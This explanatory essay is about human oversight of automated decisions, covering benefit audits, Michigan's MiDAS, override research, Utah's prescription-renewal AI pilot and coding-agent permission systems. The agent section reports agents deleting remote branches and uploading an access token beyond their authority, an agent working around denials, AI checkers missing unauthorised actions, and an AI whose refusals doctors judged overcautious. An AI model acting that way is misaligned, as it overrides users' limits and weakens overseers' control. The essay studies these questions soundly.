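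Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why regulators may rely on checklists instead of testing whether overseers notice errors. An inspector can quickly check whether an overseer has been trained, whether she has been warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. To find out whether she notices errors, people who know how to run experiments must design studies in which overseers watch a system for a set time. The results may not apply to another office, or to the same office after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems to rely too much on the checklist, because an office can pass it without any clerk ever correcting a mistake.

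### How an audit works

American unemployment insurance has had a large audit for decades. Every state draws random samples of paid and denied claims each week, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Trained investigators then reconstruct each case with verified information. Most states check at least 480 payments a year, and the ten smallest check at least 360, figures the department still used in December 2025. States also check 150 denials of each of three types: those based on past earnings, on how the person left their job, and on other conditions such as looking for work.

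Separate samples for each outcome are necessary because the rarer outcomes would otherwise hardly appear. If the benefits office drew 1,500 files from all its claims at random, only about 45 would be refusals scored 0.97, with one or two wrongful refusals among them. If it drew 300 from each score group instead, it could expect these results:

| Score | Decision | Claims | Files sampled | Errors in sample | Claims each file stands for (rounded) | Estimated errors |
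|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | pay | 70,000 | 300 | 6 | 233 | 1,400 |
| 0.20 | pay | 15,000 | 300 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 0.50 | pay | 8,000 | 300 | 150 | 27 | 4,000 |
| 0.85 | refuse | 4,000 | 300 | 45 | 13 | 600 |
| 0.97 | refuse | 3,000 | 300 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 1,500 | 270 | | 9,090 |

The office has to weight each file by the number of claims it represents. Without the weights, it would estimate from 270 errors in 1,500 files that 18% of decisions are wrong, twice the true rate.

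To avoid automation bias, the auditor should decide each claim without seeing the score or the original decision. But she also makes mistakes, and these distort the results more when the errors she is looking for are rare. If she gets 10% of claims wrong, then among 300 refusals scored 0.97, she would recognise about 8 of the 9 valid claims but also judge 29 invalid claims to be valid. The office would conclude that 12% of these refusals were wrongful, when the true figure is 3%. So a third person has to settle the 37 disagreements, preferably with more evidence.

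New evidence also matters when the auditor and the software agree, because an auditor who works from the fruit picker's payroll record alone may repeat the software's mistake. The American investigators contact claimants, employers and others, but in the 2024 figures they did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of the denials they sampled, depending on the type of denial. They also examine only the issue on which the state denied the claim, so they must know what the state decided.

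Even so, the programme has found many improper denials. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to benefits. In 2023, the rate among denials based on earnings was 11% nationally, 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. Georgia's figure comes from 146 files, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 43%, but even 27% would be a serious problem.

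The samples also helped to locate the causes of errors. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's earnings-based denials. In California, 97% of such denials contained an error, but nearly three-quarters of those errors were failures to follow the procedure for considering a worker's more recent wages, and the denial was still correct. Auditors therefore have to record whether a mistake changed the outcome. The figures show what sampling can reveal about a benefits system, but they don't measure how accurate software is, because the denials came from a mixture of staff and software.

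Auditors should also calculate error rates by group. In the benefits office's sample of 300 refusals at 0.85, about 150 would concern seasonal workers, and 42 of those would be wrongful, compared with 3 of the other 150. That difference would be easy to see. But if seasonal workers made up only one in twenty of these claims, the sample would include 15 of them, perhaps 4 with wrongful refusals, and their true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The office would have to sample more files from small groups it had reason to worry about.

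Auditing the system requires records. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists audit trails of a system's actions and decisions among the checks on human oversight. For the benefits office, a useful log would contain the software's version, the data it used, the score, the threshold that applied, and the decision. The ICO's auditing guide *Human review* adds a log of overrides with the reviewer's reasons.

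### What a sample can show

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a clean sample of 300 is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 700 mistakes in 70,000 decisions. When an audit finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of cases sampled.

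The same formula gives the sample an office needs to find a rare error. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the rate is 0.5%, it must check

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.005) ≈ 600 cases

Seeing one error wouldn't tell it much about the rate, only that the rate isn't zero.

When the sample contains errors, the office can estimate a range for the true error rate. If 9 of 300 sampled claims scored 0.97 were wrongly refused, the estimated rate is between about 1.4% and 5.6%, or between 42 and 168 people a year. This range is imprecise but may be enough to make the decision. With perfect clerks, reading all the claims at this score is worthwhile only if more than 7.5% are valid. The whole range is below that threshold, so the office can let the software keep refusing these claims.

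An audit would clearly reveal the faulty data feed described earlier, which raised the number of valid claims at 0.97 to 500. A sample of 300 refusals would contain about 50 wrongful ones instead of 9. If the office audited about six of these refusals a week, it would find roughly eight wrongful ones in the first eight weeks after the fault, instead of the usual one or two. An annual audit might not start until most of the harm had happened.

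### The power to suspend

An audit protects people only if somebody can act on its findings. *Human review* recommends that organisations set acceptable error rates in advance, report results to senior managers, and have a manual process ready in case the system performs badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight bodies that can order a system to be retrained, or restrict or withdraw its approval. If the benefits office suspended automatic refusals at 0.97, its clerks would have nearly 60 more files a week, which would take about ten hours at ten minutes each. An office without that spare staff time would find it hard to use its power to suspend.

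The office also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose it will allow at most 7.5% of refusals at 0.97 to be wrongful. If it finds 13 or fewer wrongful refusals in a sample of 300, it can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below the limit, and if it finds 33 or more, that the rate is above it. A count from 14 to 32 leaves both possible. A manager who waits for proof of failure would keep the system running at any count in that range, while one who accepts Green's burden of proof would suspend it at 14. Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than a small change in the limit.

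### Automation only while the evidence is fresh

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, turns this burden of proof into a procedure for fraud teams. The system has two thresholds with a review band between them, but it starts with no authority to approve or block any payment. The team audits random cases, waits until it knows which were fraudulent, and lets the software take over a range of scores only if

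upper estimate of the error rate + (largest expected change per period × average age of the evidence) ≤ limit

The allowance for age is there because a result from three months ago may no longer be true. Deng proves that every procedure needs some assumption of this kind, because past audits and current scores could be identical in two situations even if every current automatic decision is right in one and wrong in the other.

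Old evidence also increases the number of audits a team needs. With a 2% limit and no expected change, 149 audits without an error would be enough for 95% confidence in one range of scores. If the allowance for the evidence's age takes half the limit, the team needs 299. If it takes the whole limit, no number of audits is enough. In practice the team needs more audits than these figures, because it tests many thresholds repeatedly.

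Deng tried the procedure on three public datasets, using a scoring model trained on the earliest cases and tested on the latest. This table gives the results on the assumption that error rates don't change over time:

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | online payments | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
| Test cases | 334,125 | 140,021 | 13,123 |
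| Fraudulent or illicit | 12,249 | 211 | 828 |
| Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Cases audited at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Cases decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Cases people read, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

The automatic and human shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases that the software decides. Only Elliptic++ produced enough evidence for automatic blocking, so on the other two datasets the software could let payments through but never block them.

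For example, on one day of the IEEE-CIS test, the team had 6,643 completed audits in the range it wanted to automate. They had found 85 errors and were 15 days old on average. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software approved 2,777 payments on its own. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals. In total, 41 of the automatic approvals (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

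More auditing can reduce the total number of cases people have to read, but only up to a point. On IEEE-CIS, people had to read 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5%, because there was too little evidence to automate more. At 10% the workload fell to 23.2%, but at 30% it rose to 37.6% because the audits themselves took so much time. The workload also varies between periods, which an average doesn't show. On ULB-Worldline, people had to read more than half the cases in about 41% of the periods, and all of them in some.

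When Deng allowed for the fraud rate to rise each period by 2.5% of the limit, the automated share dropped to 5.4% on both IEEE-CIS and ULB-Worldline, and to 59.5% on Elliptic++. With an allowance of 10%, no cases were automated on any of the three. As a stress test, Deng predicted in advance that the same would happen on a fourth dataset, BAF Base, which consists of synthetic applications to open accounts. The prediction failed in all ten runs, with 99.2% of applications still automated. Because the evidence was only about a month old, the allowance used up about a tenth of the limit, and it would have had to use up 71% to 91% to stop the automation. The failure means that a team can't rely on one figure for expected change to stop automation in every setting. It doesn't mean that the software approved too much fraud, since fraud among the automatic approvals passed a separate check that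 assumed no change.

The study's main weakness is that Deng simulated the audits and the delays. No analysts took part, and each audit returned the dataset's own answer, so the workload figures leave out auditors' mistakes and the work of settling disagreements. Someone must also choose the allowance for change. In a separate simulation where the true rate was just above the limit, a team that wrongly assumed no change authorised unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time, compared with about 4% for a team that chose the right allowance.

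In the benefits office's audit of claims at 0.97, the upper estimate of the error rate is 5.6%, which is 1.9 percentage points below the limit of 7.5%. If the evidence is six months old on average, the office can be confident of staying under the limit only when the error rate rises by no more than about 0.3 points a month. The faulty data feed raised it by almost 14 points at once. An allowance for gradual change doesn't protect against a jump like that, so the office also needs a steady supply of recent cases.

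### MiDAS and the cost of a late audit

Michigan's unemployment agency checked its fraud software too late. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which made fraud accusations until August 2015, many with no human involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases in that time. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, and the agency collected it from people's wages and tax refunds.

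Warnings came within months. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that in April 2014 a judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS and threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had correctly reported that he quit his job. Other decisions showed that the software couldn't read some documents that claimants had faxed, and a consultant's report in May described missing records from the old computer system. The judges could correct only the cases in front of them. By April 2015 the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000, according to FOX 17 (2016).

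The agency began a systematic review only after it had stopped the automatic findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency first re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a larger review, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. But an error rate of 44% after a person has looked at the case supports Green's warning about false security.

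A random audit of 20 findings in the first month would have exposed the problem. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong from the start, about 17 of the 20 would have been wrong. Assuming findings came at an even rate, between the judge's decision in April 2014 and the end of automation the agency issued about 23,000 more that it later reversed. Appeals were no substitute for an audit because they resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

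In most of the reversals, the agency still believed that the person had been overpaid but no longer believed that they had intended to commit fraud. An auditor who checked only whether the person had been overpaid would therefore have approved many of MiDAS's fraud accusations. Michigan already took part in the federal sampling programme, as every state must, but that programme measures the accuracy of payments and denials. When an agency automates a new kind of decision, such as a finding of fraud, it has to sample those decisions too.

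The agency promised to refund $20.8 million, and in July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). This came too late for many people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes families who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some who still failed credit checks years later. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those accused.

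### The person wronged today

Critics of auditing object that statistics don't help the person the office wrongs today. The benefits office's audit of 600 refusals would find about 54 wrongful ones, roughly as many as appeals corrected in the earlier example, and leave another 636 in place. The fruit picker has about a one in thirteen chance of being in the sample.

Supporters can reply that an audit is more useful for finding patterns of error than for correcting the sampled cases. Once the office had found the problem with seasonal workers in the sample at 0.85, it could reopen its refusals of all 2,000 seasonal workers at that score and pay the 560 with valid claims, including those who never appealed. Reading the files would cost 600 units and prevent up to 2,240 units of harm. The office could then correct how the software treats seasonal wages, so that next year's applicants wouldn't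 need a review.

This reply depends on the office acting quickly. If it audits once a year, the fruit picker may fall behind on her rent before anyone notices the pattern, and a later payment won't fully make up for that. Weekly samples shorten the wait, but somebody still goes without money while the office gathers evidence.

The reply is also weaker for mistakes with no common cause. After the office had paid the seasonal workers and corrected the other errors in its samples, about 118 people would still be owed money. The man whose sister lent him money might be one of them, and no pattern in the data would lead an auditor to his file. The office would know from its audit roughly how many people were affected, but it wouldn't know who they were unless they appealed.

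## The case for letting the system act and limiting overrides

People who favour giving the software autonomy think the office should usually let its decisions stand. They want staff to set the rules, check the results, and override a decision only on strong evidence. If the man whose sister lent him money doesn't appeal, clerks could find his case only by reading thousands of refusals, and they would make mistakes of their own.

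Part of their case is the combined burden of staff time and errors. If clerks who get 10% of claims wrong decided all 100,000 claims, that burden would be 65,587 units a year, almost six times the 11,160 that the software produces alone. The clerks would also need 16,700 hours to read the claims, which would delay decisions for valid claimants. If the same clerks read only the 4,000 claims at 0.85, however, the total would be 10,540, which is lower than under full autonomy.

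The other argument for letting the system act is consistency. Software gives two people with identical files the same answer. If clerks err independently on 10% of claims, two people with identical valid claims have an 18% chance of getting different answers. Software also repeats its mistakes, as it did with 560 seasonal workers, but an auditor can find one repeated mistake more easily than hundreds of unrelated ones.

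### Formulas and expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern argument in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would do well in training or return to crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

Later research largely supports him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close, which still favours the formula if it costs less.

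Consistency seems to explain some of the advantage formulas have over human judges. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a separate formula to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinical psychologists had made from a personality test. The formulas generally diagnosed patients slightly better than the psychologists they imitated. They contained only knowledge the psychologists already had, but applied it the same way every time.

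These studies tested formulas against outcomes that researchers already knew, so they don't show that any particular office's software is good. Michigan's MiDAS also applied its rules consistently, but the agency later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement.

### The broken-leg exception

Meehl thought people should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. You should ignore the formula, because he almost certainly won't go. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the past data.

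The sister's loan could be a fact of this kind. If bank records show the transfer and regular repayments, the deposit wasn't income, however the software classified it. A clerk's feeling that the claimant sounds honest is much weaker evidence, because she can't check it and many people with invalid claims also sound honest.

The trouble is that people find too many broken legs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reviewed research in which experts saw a formula's conclusion and were free to change it. The experts' wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. (The next section looks at more recent evidence, including a study of bail judges.)

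This could happen for two reasons. Almost every file contains something unusual, and an unusual detail feels important even when it has little to do with the outcome. Feedback is also lopsided. A clerk who pays a claim the software wrongly refused may get a grateful letter, but probably nobody tells her when she pays an invalid one.

### How strong the evidence must be

The office can test a proposed override with the odds calculation it uses for appeals. If a claim scores 0.97, a clerk should pay it only on evidence that is at least about eight times as likely if the claim is valid as if it is invalid. Evidence of that strength is enough to lower the probability that the claim is invalid to the threshold of 0.8.

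It is easier to see why the test is so demanding by looking at all 3,000 claims at 0.97, of which 90 are valid. The table compares three facts that might prompt an override. Two-fifths of valid claimants can show each fact, but the share of invalid claimants who can show it varies. The strength of the evidence is the share of valid claimants who can show the fact divided by the share of invalid claimants who can. The last column excludes the clerks' time.

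| Fact that prompts an override | Valid claimants who can show it | Invalid claimants who can show it | Strength | Valid claims paid | Invalid claims paid | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive letter | 40% | 20% | 2 | 36 | 582 | +438 |
| An unconfirmed contract | 40% | 5% | 8 | 36 | 146 | about 0 |
| A contract the employer confirms | 40% | 1% | 40 | 36 | 29 | −115 |

The clerk helps the same 36 people in every row, and if she remembered only them, she would think she had good judgement. But with the persuasive letter she also pays 582 invalid claims, because invalid claims outnumber valid ones at this score by 32 to 1.

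Evidence counts toward an override only if it is new to the software. If the software already used the June payslip, a second copy adds nothing. Several facts together can also be weaker evidence than they seem. If three independent facts are each twice as likely when a claim is valid as when it isn't, all three together are eight times as likely. But a contract, a reference and a payslip from the same farm aren't independent, because a fake employer could supply all three.

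A clerk needs even stronger evidence to refuse a claim that the software would pay, much stronger than most hunches. At a score of 0.20, the evidence must be 16 times as likely to arise with an invalid claim as with a valid one. At a score of 0.02, it must be about 196 times as likely.

### A budget of overrides

Another way to discourage weak overrides is to limit their number. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has K overrides for T decisions. Each decision assigns one place in a housing programme to one of two households. The rule gives it to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other household if that household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference in benefit, or zero if the household chosen by the rule would benefit at least as much.

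The caseworker should override when the gain now is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later:

threshold = (future value with k overrides) − (future value with k − 1 overrides)

Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two decisions to make. The rule is right half the time, and when it is wrong, an override gains 2 units on average. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 1 unit on average, so she should use it now only if it would gain at least 1 unit. This threshold is lower if she has more overrides left and higher if she has more decisions ahead.

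Their main result is that how often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. If every gain doubles, so does the value of waiting. She should wait when a few cases offer enormous gains, and override steadily when most gains are similar. In the benefits office, overriding a refusal can save at most 4 units, so clerks would have little reason to hold overrides back. They would have more reason if a few refusals led to evictions and the office counted that harm.

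Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing without advice from an algorithm. The researchers reconstructed the usual rule by fitting a small decision tree that predicted placements from 34 facts about each household, and counted any placement that differed from its prediction as an override.

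Overrides varied with the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the rule were 19% lower. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The model predicts this Monday increase when gains are similar, but the paper acknowledges that a backlog of hard cases from the weekend would also produce it.

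These caseworkers had no override budget, so the data can't show whether one would improve decisions. Some of the "overrides" may also be cases where the tree represented the usual practice incorrectly. The paper's advice is milder than a quota. It recommends that tools help staff judge when to use an override, as well as which cases deserve one.

A hard limit on overrides would work badly in the benefits office. A limit of 100 a year at 0.97 would cover the usual 90 valid claims, but after the faulty data feed there would be 500. Clerks would reach the limit when the software most needed correcting, and at least 400 people would stay refused, at a cost of 1,600 units. The office would do better to investigate the software at the hundredth override and let the clerks continue.

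### Autonomy in stages

An organisation can start with a person checking every decision and remove checks as evidence accumulates, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how far to trust a system. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI questions patients and decides whether to renew their medication. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

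The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets narrow terms. It runs for 12 months and covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, excluding controlled substances. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label, and the system checks a prescription database before asking about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system must pass cases outside its guidelines to a doctor. Doctronic must report monthly how often doctors agree with the system's approvals and refusals, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

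In phase one, a doctor checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. Accounts of phase two conflict. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes it as a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, followed by random sampling in phase three. If doctors reviewed one decision for each of 1,000 patients and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors would probably be below about 0.3%. If they reviewed only 100 decisions and found none, they could rule out only rates above about 3%.

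The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommendations, at least one doctor agreed. The doctors also judged 31% of the AI's refusals to be too cautious.

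That means that for every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing 720 and refused 280. Neither doctor accepted about 22 of the recommendations to renew, and about 87 of the refusals were unnecessary. The 97% figure is generous, because one doctor's approval is enough and the reviewers were Doctronic's own. The state has begun an independent review. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, but the phase-one results are for the cautious version, so a looser one would need new evidence.

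After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of incidents is reassuring about AI supervised by a doctor, but it is weaker evidence about AI alone, since a doctor could stop any dangerous prescription renewal. The disagreements between doctors and the AI are more informative, and Doctronic's analysis rated the risk in the reported cases as minor to moderate at most.

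An automated system that renews prescriptions can also lack a fact that should change its decision. A patient may forget to mention a hospital stay that makes a drug unsafe, and the system can't refer the case for human review if nothing in its data indicates a problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records.

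Utah's doctors had little say in the first stage. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor still reviewed every refill. The two have since formed a working group. In October the state approved three more pilots, for refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because no doctor has already judged the drug suitable.

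### Agents that take many actions

Doctronic's system makes one decision per request, while an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. An agent processing a claim for the benefits office might fetch payroll records, read documents, update the file, draft a letter and send it. The office could have a clerk approve every action, approve only the risky kinds, or watch the agent and interrupt it if needed.

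Most of the public data comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Their developers have an interest in showing that users can safely check less, but they also have the best records.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly every action it asks to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them, but Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. Others switch off the permission checks, which are off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. When the agent presents a plan for the whole task, however, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan at least gives them something worth reading, though they may often reject it because of a preference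 about the work rather than a worry about safety.

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers by risk. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. A separate AI model checks all other actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond the user's request. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. This "auto mode" has been the default on most of Anthropic's plans since August 2026.

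OpenAI has a similar design for its agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with 10,000 actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720, but a second agent reviewed those instead and denied 7. Codex found another way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user only 3 times.

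Users can also define the classes themselves, usually too broadly. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says users can approve one action or all actions of that type for the session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, that permission allows almost everything the approval step was meant to catch.

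Anthropic's main evidence for automatic checks is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check would have blocked 89%. The testers may have taken less care in a test environment than they would with their own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

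Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, and argues against laws that would require approval of every action.

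That conclusion is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption also depends on someone watching, but the longest turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, and an agent can delete a database in a second.

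For the benefits office, basing approval on risk looks best. The agent could fetch records and draft letters freely, but a clerk would approve any action that refuses a claim or stops a payment. The office would still need to limit the combined effect of permitted actions, because an agent with permission to request one document from a claimant could request the same document from 10,000 of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking an agent's authority at the moment of each action, but lists limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

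### Completing a task and governing

In November 2026, a dispute arose over how far this kind of delegation should go. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta supported keeping people in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

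The distinction fits the case for autonomy quite well. The benefits office can let software decide whether one claim is valid while people decide that a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment. The distinction is harder to apply to the whole caseload, because a system that decides 100,000 claims a year has a large effect on who gets public money. If staff are rarely allowed to override the system and nobody reconsiders the 4 to 1 ratio, the office has handed over some of its control over who gets that money, as well as the individual decisions.

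### Irreversible actions and unrecognised limits

Critics of autonomy point out that some mistakes can't be undone. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code store), and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, paying it later doesn't return a family to the flat it has lost.

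Supporters can answer that irreversible actions are rare enough for people to approve individually. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, which would mean 8 approvals for every 1,000 actions. That seems manageable, and even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. The 0.8% estimate also came from an AI model, and a person can approve irreversible actions only if the system recognises them.

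The other objection is that a system can't be relied on to recognise its own limits. Agents can do so to some extent. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. A separate checker helps, but it also has limits. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's checker missed 17%, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer isn't designed to catch an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

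In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment would still have got through. Willison wants more independent tests, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm, because that protection doesn't depend on the agent or its checker detecting a danger.

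The benefits office could apply the same idea by making its software unable to send more than, say, 200 refusals a week, when it normally sends about 135. If a fault suddenly doubled the number of refusals, the software would stop at 200. The limit would not have helped with the faulty data feed, because the feed changed which people the software refused but not how many.

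## Do human overrides correct the system's mistakes?

People who want clerks to decide the serious or unclear cases expect overrides to remove more mistakes than they add. People who want to limit overrides expect the reverse, and the older research on formulas and experts supports their view. More recent studies followed judges, social workers, recruiters and admissions officers who saw a score and could disregard it. Some improved on the software, and others did worse than chance. The difference seems to depend mainly on what they knew that the software didn't.

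### Why overrides are hard to grade

To tell whether an override corrected a mistake, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, which is often unknown. For example, an American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can learn whether he would miss a hearing or get arrested again only if she releases him. If she detains him against an algorithm's advice, nobody learns whether she was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on AI and judges.

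Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same risk score, releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80, 12 miss court or are arrested again. If she chose the 20 no better than at random, about 3 of them would have done the same had they been released. If she is good at spotting risks that the score misses, perhaps 10 would have. Her record is identical either way, because the 20 were never released. Researchers can't assume that the 20 would have behaved like the 80, because that presumes the judge noticed nothing useful beyond the score, and whether she did is what they are trying to find out.

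The benefits office can avoid this problem by auditing refused claims, because each claim was either valid or invalid on the day it was refused. Auditors can't check decisions to jail people in the same way, because they can't find out what someone in jail would have done if released.

Researchers can also evaluate people's decisions against a goal those people weren't pursuing, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, the offender's age was one of the factors associated with a lighter sentence. A researcher who looked only at later crimes might count the lighter sentence as a mistake, but a judge may believe that a 19-year-old deserves one whatever his risk of reoffending. Bail is easier to study because many American laws require judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit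 a new offence.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most careful attempt to solve both problems. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points system used each defendant's age, criminal record and current charges to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest arrest score, about 16% of cases. The judges detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

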